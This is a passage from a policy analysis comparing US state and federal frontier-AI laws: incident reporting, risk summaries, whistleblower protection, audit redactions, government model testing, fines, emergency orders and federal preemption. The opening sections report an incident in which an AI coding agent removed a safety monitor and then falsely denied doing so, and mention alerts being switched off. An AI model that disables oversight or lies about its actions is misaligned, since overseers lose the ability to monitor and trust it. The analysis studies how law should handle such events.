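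The October 6 case comes much closer to fitting the clause. The agent removed a monitor during real work and gave a false answer about it. But the clause covers deception used "to subvert" monitoring, and the monitor was already gone when the agent answered. A regulator could argue that the false answer helped keep the monitor off. OpenAI could argue that the agent might have unknowingly copied code that lacked the monitor, which would make its answer a mistake rather than a deception.

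OpenAI would also have to decide whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". None of the texts gives a baseline for the increase. Removing one monitor in a coding job is very unlikely to lead to 50 deaths. But evading a developer's control is one of the listed kinds of catastrophic incident, and if a model removes a monitor and denies it, that is at least some evidence that it might do the same when more is at stake.

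| Incident | State laws | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, June 18 | No report | Probably a report, as loss of control |
| Alerts switched off, October 3 | Probably no report | Unclear; possibly loss of control |
| Monitor removed and removal denied, October 6 | Unclear | Unclear, but deception and loss of control are both arguable |

Only SB 53 applied at the time. If OpenAI discovered the October 6 incident on the same day and considered it reportable, it had until October 21 to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI published an account on October 20, but that was not a report to the office. Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts incident reports from public records requests.

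The deception clause also gives developers a reason not to investigate thoroughly. As long as a company can't explain an agent's behavior, it can maintain that it hasn't discovered any deception. The "reasonable belief" standard weakens this excuse without removing it, since the facts still have to point to deception rather than a mistake. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model disables or weakens safety monitoring without permission in real use, so that no one would have to judge the model's motives within 72 hours.

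Starting on January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor a yearly report with anonymized information on the incidents it has reviewed. A total of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models caused no accidents or that the accidents didn't meet the definition of an incident.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send regulators summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Regulators get little other regular information about unreleased models, which may be a company's most capable.

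The summaries are due every three months unless the developer proposes another reasonable schedule. New York's regulator has to agree to the new schedule, and under the bill the Under Secretary would have to as well. In California the developer only has to notify the state. Illinois requires the emergency agency's agreement, but the wording is unclear about whether this applies to the schedule or only to later updates.

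The main weakness is that the state laws require a summary of "any assessment" the developer has made, so a developer that has made none has nothing to send. The developer's framework makes this somewhat less likely, because it must cover how the company assesses risks from internal use, one of ten required topics. A company that promises to assess every model before staff use it must do so, but if it promises assessments only "where appropriate", it could send nothing for a year.

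The bill would instead require "a summary of an assessment" on each date, which arguably means the developer must have done an assessment. This difference matters because the bill does not list managing risks from internal use as a separate framework topic.

Even a diligent developer can send regulators very little. Suppose its staff start using a new model in January. The safety team runs 40 tests of whether the model can get around oversight, gets two worrying results and writes a 60-page assessment. In late March, the company sends the regulator a half-page summary concluding that the risk is low. Officials can't see the two results, and by then the company may have replaced the model. METR found an inaccurate claim about a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report only because it could read some of the underlying correspondence. An official who had only the half-page summary couldn't find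 such an error.

If no summary arrives in June, the regulator also can't tell whether the developer made no assessment or forgot to send one. Regulators could easily fix this by requiring developers to list, every three months, the frontier models their staff use, the date each came into use, and whether the company has assessed it. New York could probably do this by rule, since its office may consider further reporting requirements.

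### Registration of owners and contacts

From January 1, 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement includes the company's names and addresses and three contacts, the first of whom must handle official inquiries. California does not require a disclosure statement of this kind.

A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so the list will often be empty. Federal securities law already requires most investors with more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their stakes. New York requires renewal every two years and Illinois every year, or sooner if the information changes materially. The FRONTIER Act bill copies the Illinois version and would apply it a year after enactment.

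A registered contact would let officials call the right person immediately. OpenAI's September email went to an inbox that Australian staff checked once a day, according to Bot Mutiny, and the agency that received it didn't contact OpenAI for details until twelve days later.

The ownership lists could also help officials check whether auditors are independent. For example, a fund with large stakes in both a private developer and its auditor would appear on the developer's list. But Illinois doesn't collect the same information about auditors, so an official would have to find the fund's stake in the auditor from another source.

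The statement doesn't have to name any models, so a registered company could have several that officials don't know about. Start-ups below the revenue threshold don't register, so a state might first learn that such a company exists when the company reports an incident.

### Who receives the audit reports

An Illinois auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to send a redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The federal bill's compliance audit would work the same way, except that the copy would go to the Under Secretary, the U.S. attorney general and any state attorneys general who have opted in. A federal IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

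Suppose an assessor reports on March 1 that a company never ran its biological weapons tests on a model already on sale. The Under Secretary would have an IVO's report that day, but Illinois officials might not see an auditor's report until March 31, after the developer had decided what to redact.

The audits may not catch missing incident reports. The Illinois audit covers the Act's section on frameworks and related disclosures, but incident reporting is in a separate section. The framework has to describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor can check whether staff followed that description. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported every incident to the state. The bill's compliance audit has the same limit.

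An auditor who happened to find an unreported incident could report it as a member of the public, which all four texts allow, but the developer's confidentiality rules might forbid the auditor from doing so.

### What employees may disclose

Employees may know about an incident their company didn't report or an assessment it didn't make. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to silence or punish certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the violation or danger exists, but not proof.

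| | SB 53 | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law protects | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | The same |
| Whom they may tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers and some colleagues | The same, plus the emergency management agency |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers | Large developers |
| Attorney's fees for an employee who wins | At the court's discretion | No rule |
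| Burden of proof | Shifts to the developer | No rule |
| Court order against retaliation during the case | Available | No rule |

The company must use its internal channel to give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. It must also tell its officers and directors about the disclosures at least every quarter, except for those whom the employee has accused.

Gluck mentions contractors as well as employees, but SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing these risks. The programmer who got the false answer from the agent on October 6 might not qualify, despite being well placed to notice the problem. Both laws leave in place the states' general whistleblower laws, which protect other employees who report violations.

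California's protection is also much easier to enforce. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not this rule. Its Act creates no private right to sue, and retaliation is not among the violations that carry a civil penalty. A dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which does allow lawsuits.

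Illinois also made a drafting error that could discourage employees from coming forward. The Act exempts employee reports made under Section 30 from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Other exemptions might still protect the employee's identity, and the legislature could fix the mistake by correcting the section number.

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act bill has whistleblower rules. New York's general labor law does protect employees who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, an employee could use the confidential channel for reports from the public, but the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee it identified as the source.

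Even SB 53 would have done little for an OpenAI employee who wanted to warn Australia in August about the breach, because the law doesn't cover disclosures to foreign governments. The employee could have gone to California's attorney general instead, but the breach probably didn't violate SB 53 or pose a catastrophic danger.

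## What regulators may demand and what can be withheld from them

A report or a tip can alert officials to a problem, but officials usually need the company's own records to find out how serious it is. Illinois gives its officials only a redacted copy of the yearly audit, the most useful of these records. The proposed FRONTIER Act would give federal officials full access to the assessments of the largest developers, and a rival Senate bill would let the government demand the models themselves.

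### What a developer may black out

Developers may remove sensitive passages from the documents they have to publish. Take an Illinois audit report with two bad findings: a vice president waived the biological weapons test for two models, and anyone with a contractor's badge could have copied their weights. Under the rules of the Illinois General Assembly, the developer would handle the report as follows:

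1. It looks for a permitted ground. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The badge problem qualifies because a thief could exploit it. The waiver is only embarrassing, so it has to stay in.
2. It describes in the published version what it removed and why, for example "one paragraph on building access, withheld for cybersecurity". It can shorten or omit this description if the description would itself give away the secret.
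3. It keeps the removed text for at least five years.
4. It publishes the redacted report and sends the same version to the state.

The developer does not need outside approval for the ground it cites for a redaction. If it also redacts the waiver and describes both passages as "building access", officials see only two redacted passages with a plausible label.

California and New York have nearly the same rules for redacting what developers publish. The FRONTIER Act bill, in the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, adds a ground for redaction: protecting the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This could justify removing much of a framework, since a framework largely describes such mechanisms. The bill also drops the word "necessary" for frameworks, transparency reports and compliance audits. It is stricter about federal IVOs' reports, from which a developer could remove only what is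 "reasonably necessary", though it also allows redactions there for personal privacy. The Under Secretary could set standards for justifying redactions in both cases.

### Whether Illinois officials can get the full audit report

In Illinois, the emergency management agency and the attorney general can ask a developer for access to the audit report, but only "with redactions", so a request gets them nothing they don't already have. Yet the Act's public-records section exempts from disclosure "any unredacted version" of the report in either office's possession, along with any of the auditor's notes and work papers they hold. The legislature evidently expected officials to have full copies at times, but the Act gives them no power to subpoena one or to inspect a company's files.

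Regulators might get an auditor's findings through other laws. Illinois's Consumer Fraud Act lets the attorney general demand documents and question people under oath about deceptive business practices. A developer that told its customers it tests every model would be open to such an investigation if its auditor had found that it doesn't. A company that made no such promise would be harder to pursue under the act, however serious the auditor's finding.

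The state has a good argument that it can still use a general power to demand documents, though the developer might object that the AI law's specific rule, a redacted copy, overrides that power. The Act's duties are "cumulative" with duties under other laws and don't relieve anyone of those other duties, which include complying with a valid subpoena.

California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, can probably subpoena a developer's test logs. State law lets department heads subpoena records on matters within their jurisdiction before filing a lawsuit, and the California Supreme Court has held that they may do so just to make sure that nobody is breaking the law.

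New York's attorney general can investigate and subpoena businesses over repeated or persistent illegality. That power would cover a developer that keeps breaking its commitments, but perhaps not one that skips a single test. The Department of Financial Services can also issue subpoenas, but its powers come from laws on banking, insurance and other financial services, and it is unclear how far they extend to AI developers.

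So general powers fill most of the gap in California and less of it in the other two states. They work best once officials suspect something specific, but the blacked-out paragraph may contain what would have made them suspicious. A developer can also ask a court to narrow a subpoena, which can take months. Illinois could avoid these problems by giving the two offices the full report on request, because the Act already contains the exemption that would keep it from the public.

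### The contradiction in the federal audit rules

The FRONTIER Act bill borrows the Illinois rule for its compliance audits. The Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general could ask to see the auditor's report, but only in redacted form. But the same section requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes under that section, including the audit report, to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The two provisions therefore seem to conflict over what the Under Secretary may see.

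A company can obey both clauses by sending two copies, and nothing in the audit clause forbids officials from seeing more, though a developer could argue that the audit clause is more specific and should prevail. The duty to send full copies also covers frameworks and transparency reports, so it would be odd to exempt the audit report, the only one of these documents written by an outsider.

Even on that reading, the U.S. attorney general, who would have to sue the developer, has a right only to the redacted version and would depend on the Under Secretary to share the unredacted one. The access clause appears to be left over from the Illinois text, and changing "redacted" to "unredacted" would fix it.

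### Access to the evidence behind an IVO's report

The bill is much clearer for very large developers. The Under Secretary and the U.S. attorney general can each request an IVO's unredacted report and its "supporting materials" from the developer or the IVO. If the IVO concludes that a model's safeguards stopped 98% of attacks, officials can read the transcripts to judge how strong the attacks were.

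They couldn't use this right to get a test log that the IVO never asked to see, because such a log doesn't support the report. The bill also sets no fine for refusing to hand over these materials. Its list of violations that carry a fine omits that duty but includes the clause that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, which places no duty on developers. The drafters probably cited the wrong clause letter. Even without a correction, the U.S. attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, or the Under Secretary could request the materials from the IVO, which would lose its license if it refused.

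Officials could also challenge what the developer hides from the public. The developer would have 30 days after an IVO's report arrives to publish a redacted version. If the Under Secretary, the U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, that official could request a review. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to complete it, reading the full text in private if necessary. A developer that had removed too much could owe up to $1 million a day.

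Journalists, researchers and the IVO have no right to request a review. The bill also provides no such review for frameworks, transparency reports or compliance audits, although the Under Secretary could write redaction procedures for those.

### Ordering another assessment

Officials can't always tell from the evidence whether a finding is right, so they may need the Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments. These could repeat earlier tests, check corrections, or monitor a significant change in risk, for instance after a critical safety incident.

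Suppose one IVO gets past a model's safeguards in 4 of 200 attempts (2%), and a second IVO later does so in 18 of 200 (9%). If the attacks and the safeguards were equally strong both times, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 comparisons. The second team may have been better at attacking, or the developer may have weakened a filter in the meantime. Officials could find out by having the second team repeat the original 200 attempts. If about 2% still succeeded, the first IVO's methods were probably the problem. If 9% did, the safeguards had probably weakened, and the developer would need to explain why.

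The bill sets no deadline for an ordered assessment and doesn't settle who pays for it. It also gives the Under Secretary no right to have government staff run the tests; an IVO has to do the work. Developers that are large but not very large are not subject to ordered assessments.

### Public-records requests

Companies will resist sharing sensitive records with officials if anyone can then get them through a public-records request. Illinois exempts audit records, incident reports and assessments of internal use from these requests. The federal bill exempts IVOs' reports and supporting materials.

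That federal exemption covers only what officials receive under the bill's section on IVOs. They would receive incident reports and unredacted frameworks under a different section, so only the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act could protect those documents, chiefly the one for trade secrets and confidential business information. The Supreme Court read that exemption broadly in 2019, and it would probably protect most of what developers submit, though perhaps not an accident report with no commercial value.

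The bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act also cites only the act as a whole. Since 2009, a new law that exempts records from the act is supposed to cite the specific paragraph that recognizes such exemptions. A court might honor the bill's exemption anyway, but adding the paragraph number would avoid a dispute.

Confidentiality also protects officials from scrutiny. If a state received a worrying incident report and did nothing for six months, the public would have no easy way to find out.

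### What the Department of Energy could demand

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would have the government test models itself. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of enactment. Every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, whatever its revenue. On request, it would have to give the Secretary of Energy whatever the program needs, which could include:

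- the system's underlying code;
- its training data;
- the model weights;
- the software that runs it (the text has "interface engine", probably a slip for "inference engine");
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

No auditor under the Illinois Act or the FRONTIER Act bill has such a clear right to the model. Government testers with the weights on their own computers could also keep the company from seeing which tests they ran. The bill calls for classified testing, including tests in which teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers try to defeat safeguards.

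The tests would estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers loss of control, scheming and weaponization by a foreign adversary, as well as a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. The Department of Energy knows a good deal about weapons, but it is less clear how its staff would test a model's effect on the labor market.

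A developer that refused to take part couldn't deploy its system and would owe at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. But the bill wouldn't require systems to pass any test. A developer that gave the department everything it requested could learn that its model would help a terrorist build a weapon and still release the model the next day without violating the bill.

The program's purpose is to gather evidence for later rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligent AI, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. That seems likely, since officials with classified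 evidence that a model was dangerous would find it hard to do nothing. Supporters may see growth into active regulation as an advantage.

### Voluntary federal testing

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models for national security risks before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

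On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a separate arrangement for AI models' hacking abilities. The order directs several agencies to develop classified benchmarks for these abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

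The length of access was disputed. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, reports that a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is only the upper limit, so a developer that offered two days would still be taking part.

The administration finalized its voluntary AI safety tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official didn't immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House still hadn't published the testing framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In August,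 DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but didn't identify the companies taking part.

Agencies could set up voluntary testing in two months, while the bills are still pending in Congress, and a company may be more candid with testers who can't fine it. The NSA also knows attack methods that no private auditor would. But a developer can leave the program at any time, including when it expects a bad result, and outsiders can't tell whether a company submitted a model for testing before releasing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes strengthening the order, argues that the public shouldn't have to accept AI's most consequential outputs on faith in institutions instead of verifiable evidence.

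The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates classified benchmarks and a review window before release. If Congress later wanted to make testing compulsory, much of the necessary structure would already exist.

| | Federal IVOs (FRONTIER Act bill) | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
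| Who must take part | Very large developers | Every developer above 10^26 operations | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tester | Licensed private assessor | Department of Energy | The Center | Federal agencies, with the NSA in a leading role |
| What officials can get | Full reports and supporting materials | Code, training data, weights and training details | Whatever the developer agrees to | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
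| Subject | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk, civil liberties, competition and labor markets | National security risks | Hacking ability |
| Release after a bad result | Allowed, unless the government issues an emergency order | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Public version of results | Redacted report | No requirement | No requirement | No requirement |

### Security, trade secrets and staffing

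The main security objection is that a government copy of a model gives thieves a second place to steal it from. If they had a 3% chance each year of stealing a model from its developer and a 1% chance of stealing it from the government, the second copy would raise the total risk only modestly, to about 4%. The bigger worry is that one break-in at a government site could expose every developer's models at once. The federal security record adds to this worry, since in 2015 the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people.

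On the other hand, the Department of Energy's laboratories have guarded nuclear weapon designs for decades. Testers could also do most of their work on the developer's machines and take a copy of the weights only when a test required it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would allow but not require this approach, and it sets no security standards for what developers hand over. The June order is better here because it makes government access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk protections.

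Developers also fear for their trade secrets, since an official who has read several companies' training methods might later work for a competitor. Regulators handle this problem in other industries. Bank examiners routinely read confidential loan files, and a federal criminal law already forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without authorization.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no confidentiality clause of its own. This could matter because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the government might owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing secrets the company had submitted under a statutory guarantee of confidentiality, but not for secrets submitted without one. Developers have a good case for a written guarantee, but that doesn't justify withholding the records.

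Access to evidence is also of little use unless someone can interpret it. Chemical Facility Security News notes that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides no new money for its program. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary charge large developers for the cost of registering them, but it sets aside no money for reviewing IVOs' reports.

In June a House committee advanced a separate bill to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

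Illinois has a simpler source of funding, because its emergency management agency must charge large developers the full cost of administering the Act. If that cost were $4 million a year and eight companies qualified, each would pay $500,000 under an even split, which any company above the revenue threshold can afford. Hiring specialists will be harder than funding the work, because AI companies pay them far more than a state agency does.

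A small staff can learn a lot by sampling. Reading 40,000 test transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 6,700 hours, or three and a half years. Reading a random sample of 1,000 would take about a month and would reveal most widespread problems, though it could easily miss a rare one. An AI model could read the rest, but officials might not want to rely on a model from the company under investigation.

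### Penalties for refusing, skipping and lying

| Conduct | Illinois Act | FRONTIER Act bill | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required audit, assessment or test | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day and no deployment |
| Refusing access to an auditor | No specific penalty, but arguably the same as skipping the audit | Up to $1 million a day | Not applicable |
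| Refusing officials' request for evidence | Only under other laws | No fine for withholding an IVO's supporting materials, but a court order is possible | At least $1 million a day and no deployment |
| False statements about safety | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million a day, for certain reports only | No specific rule |
| Operating without registration | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day | Not applicable |

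SB 53 caps California's fines at $1 million per violation, and New York's fines follow the same scale as Illinois's. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so a developer can't be fined in either state for skipping one.

The state fines are small for these companies. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. A fairly thorough audit may also cost about $1 million, so a company that skipped its first Illinois audit and paid the maximum fine might spend about as much as if it had complied. Higher fines for later violations make repeated evasion more expensive than compliance, and the embarrassment would probably hurt the company more than the fines.

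Fines under the federal bill accrue daily, so a developer that locked out its auditor for 90 days could owe $90 million. A false claim in a transparency report is arguably a continuing violation for as long as the report stays online uncorrected, so the maximum fine for it could also grow very large, provided the government could prove that the developer knew the claim was inaccurate. Unlike the state fines, the bill's fines for violating the transparency section also apply to small frontier developers.

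### Emergency orders

The most powerful measure in the FRONTIER Act bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the three state laws has an equivalent. The bill would also make the Secretary's orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground.

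An order might unfold like this:

1. On June 1, an IVO determines that a model's weak safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk. It has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.
2. On June 5, the Secretary issues a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if there isn't time.
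3. On June 12, the developer applies for a hearing. It had until June 15 to do so.
4. By July 12, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide, after showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
5. By July 19, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written account of the facts, or the provisional order lapses.

A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Violating either kind of order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could review a provisional order in the meantime only on constitutional grounds, but they could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful.

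If a provisional order lapses, the Secretary can't issue another for substantially the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. A Secretary who acted on weak evidence would have about six weeks to strengthen it, and usually only one attempt. The bill's section on emergency orders doesn't let the Secretary demand documents or inspect a model, so the Secretary would need another way to get evidence.

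The Secretary should have plenty of information about a very large developer, including the IVO's reports, the transcripts behind them and any assessments that the Under Secretary has ordered. (A new assessment could easily take longer than six weeks.) The Secretary could have almost no information about other companies. The Secretary could shut down any frontier developer's model, but a start-up with $40 million in revenue has no IVO, no compliance audit and no duty to send summaries of internal risks. If it built the most dangerous model in the country, the Secretary might have only its transparency report, any incidents it reported and whatever an employee chose to disclose.

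The voluntary tests might help if the start-up took part. But the Secretary must give the developer "all information" used to justify the order before the hearing, with no exception for classified results or confidential sources. If an employee's tip led to the order, the company could receive that tip a few weeks later. Congress could protect such sources by letting a hearing officer review sensitive evidence privately and give the developer a summary.

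The July bill gives officials few ways to make a developer fix a dangerous weakness between an IVO's advice and an emergency order. Its two lead sponsors, Trahan and Obernolte, appear to have noticed this gap. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reports that they have released a revised outline with corrective orders for serious risks that developers leave unaddressed. If those orders don't require an imminent catastrophe, officials could act on a worrying assessment while there was still time to check it. The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said in September that the FRONTIER Act would no longer advance, so the revision will probably have to wait for the new Congress in January.

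## How the federal bill would change the state laws

If the new Congress revives the FRONTIER Act, it will have to decide how much of the three state laws to leave in place. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can also let states set stricter rules, as it does with the federal minimum wage, and California requires employers to pay more. The bill would forbid states to add certain rules, but only on three subjects.

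### What section 9 would block

Under section 9 of the bill, no state or city could adopt or enforce a requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, including frameworks and test results;
- outside audits, evaluations or certifications that relate to catastrophic risk;
- reports to government about AI safety or security incidents.

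The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the clause as "aimed at" laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois Act. If it works as the sponsors intend, the likely results are:

| State duty | Where it applies | Effect of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing frameworks and transparency reports | All three states | Goes |
| Reporting incidents to the state | All three states | Goes |
| Sending the state summaries of risk from internal use | All three states | Goes |
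| Yearly audit | Illinois | Goes |
| Following one's own framework | All three states | Unclear |
| Not making false statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | Unclear, but general fraud laws stay |
| Registering owners and contacts | New York, Illinois | Unclear |
| Protecting whistleblowers | California, Illinois | Stays |

It is unclear whether the bill would override a state's requirement that developers follow their frameworks, because the bill's first subject covers only disclosure. A state could argue that it may still punish a developer for skipping a promised test, even if it can no longer require the developer to publish the promise. It is also unclear whether the bill would override state registration requirements, because it mentions registration only as part of the auditing subject, while the state registers cover ownership and contact details.

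Whistleblower protection should survive the federal bill because it isn't about a developer's disclosures, audits or incident reports. This is important because the bill has no whistleblower rules of its own. SB 53 also calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and the federal bill wouldn't affect that.

Section 9 also has four exceptions. States could keep general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchase and use of AI.

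Outside disclosure, audits and incident reports, states would keep more power than the sponsors may have intended. The bill would block the independent testing in California's November recommendations, but the recommendations also include an emergency shutdown power and a cap on recursive self-improvement, which fall outside those three subjects. Developers could still challenge such rules, because courts also strike down state laws that obstruct the purpose of a federal one. They might argue that only the Secretary of Commerce should be able to stop a dangerous model, but the bill limits only federal officials to acting through the Secretary's emergency orders.

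A state could probably also require developers to notify the victims of a break-in by an AI agent, because the third subject covers only reports to government. OpenAI favors such a rule. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer calls for prompt written notice when a model under development bypasses another organization's security and accesses its protected systems or data.

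### Developers that no law would cover

The federal duties apply to frontier developers, but section 9 protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model from state requirements on catastrophic risk. For example, if a company trained a specialized biology model with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the frontier threshold, the bill wouldn't require it to disclose anything about catastrophic risk, and states couldn't require it either.

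The third subject is broader still because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any kind. Read literally, it might block California's requirement that companies testing self-driving cars report collisions. A court would probably reject that reading because the heading refers to frontier AI, but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting section 9 to frontier developers and catastrophic risk.

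### Whether existing laws are "new"

The word "new" could defeat much of the clause's purpose. California could argue that section 9 blocks only laws later than the bill, and that SB 53 is older. The June discussion draft left less room for this argument because, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains, it would have stopped states from "continuing in effect" laws that specifically regulate AI model development. The July bill has no such phrase, so a court might infer that Congress meant to spare existing laws.

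Developers would reply that "new" means anything beyond what federal law requires. They could add that a ban on enforcing state laws would serve little purpose unless it covered existing ones, since the bill also forbids states to adopt such laws. The summary from Trahan's office supports the developers, but it isn't part of the bill, and either side could win. Congress could settle the question by naming the three state laws in section 9.

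The timing needs fixing too. Section 9 has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, while most of the federal duties start later. Suppose the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, and courts applied section 9 to existing laws:

1. On March 1, California and New York could no longer enforce their framework or incident-reporting rules.
2. The Under Secretary would have until August 28 to set up a channel for federal incident reports.
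3. Large developers would not need a federal framework or a compliance auditor until March 1, 2028.

Developers could therefore go a year without a legal duty to have a framework, and officials might get no incident reports for six months. The duty to publish transparency reports would begin at once. Congress could avoid these gaps by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

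### California's auditor registry

AB 1405, the law creating California's registry, would probably survive because it regulates auditors and section 9 protects only developers. SB 813's voluntary designation of California IVOs would probably survive for the same reason.

The registry would cover fewer frontier AI audits, because it applies only to audits of compliance with state law. If California could no longer enforce SB 53's framework duty, few audits of catastrophic risk would fall under it. A firm auditing compliance with a framework that federal law requires presumably wouldn't need to register. Auditors who check compliance with other California AI laws still would.

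If California tried to make federal IVOs register anyway, it would probably lose in court. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that Florida couldn't require a federally registered patent practitioner to have a state law license to do patent work there.

### The three-year limit in the June draft

The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked more kinds of state law than the July bill, but only for three years. It would have blocked any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model, so a California cap on recursive self-improvement would have been invalid for those three years. It exempted both general laws and rules on how companies offer or use AI after release. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many laws don't clearly separate development from use. For example, a chatbot law that required changes to a model's training could have been treated as regulating either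 one.

The three-year limit on preemption didn't win over many of the draft's critics. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although one of its two sponsors was a Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broad preemption had already proved unpopular in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

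The July bill narrowed the subjects on which it preempts state law but dropped the time limit on preemption. A time limit would make sense because so much of the bill is untested. If no qualified IVO applied for a license, the largest developers would never have an adequacy assessment, and no state could require one. With a three-year limit, Congress would have to fix that problem in that time or let the states try to fix it.

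### What state attorneys general would get in exchange

A state attorney general could opt in to the federal scheme, even in a state with no AI law. The attorney general would then receive incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, redacted compliance audits and IVOs' reports. In some ways this information is better than what states get now, since the bill's incident reports would include model-weight thefts that hurt nobody.

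The bill is somewhat unclear about which version of an IVO's report a state would see. One clause lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the complete reports that IVOs send the Under Secretary, but another has the developer send attorneys general a redacted copy. They have no right to the supporting evidence.

The emergency agencies in California and Illinois would stop receiving incident reports, because only attorneys general can opt in. The opt-in also depends on rules that the Under Secretary "may" write, with no deadline, so an Under Secretary who disliked state involvement could choose not to write them.

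An attorney general who had opted in could sue for the bill's fines and for court orders. Suppose a large developer should have hired a compliance auditor by March 1 and didn't:

1. In mid-April, Illinois sends the U.S. attorney general and the Under Secretary notice and a copy of its complaint, then sues. If advance notice isn't feasible, it can send both when it files.
2. The U.S. attorney general may join the case and appeal the result, but can't veto the suit.
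3. On May 1, the U.S. attorney general files a separate suit over the same failure. Illinois's case must stop.
4. If a court dismisses the federal suit without a binding decision on the merits, Illinois can continue.

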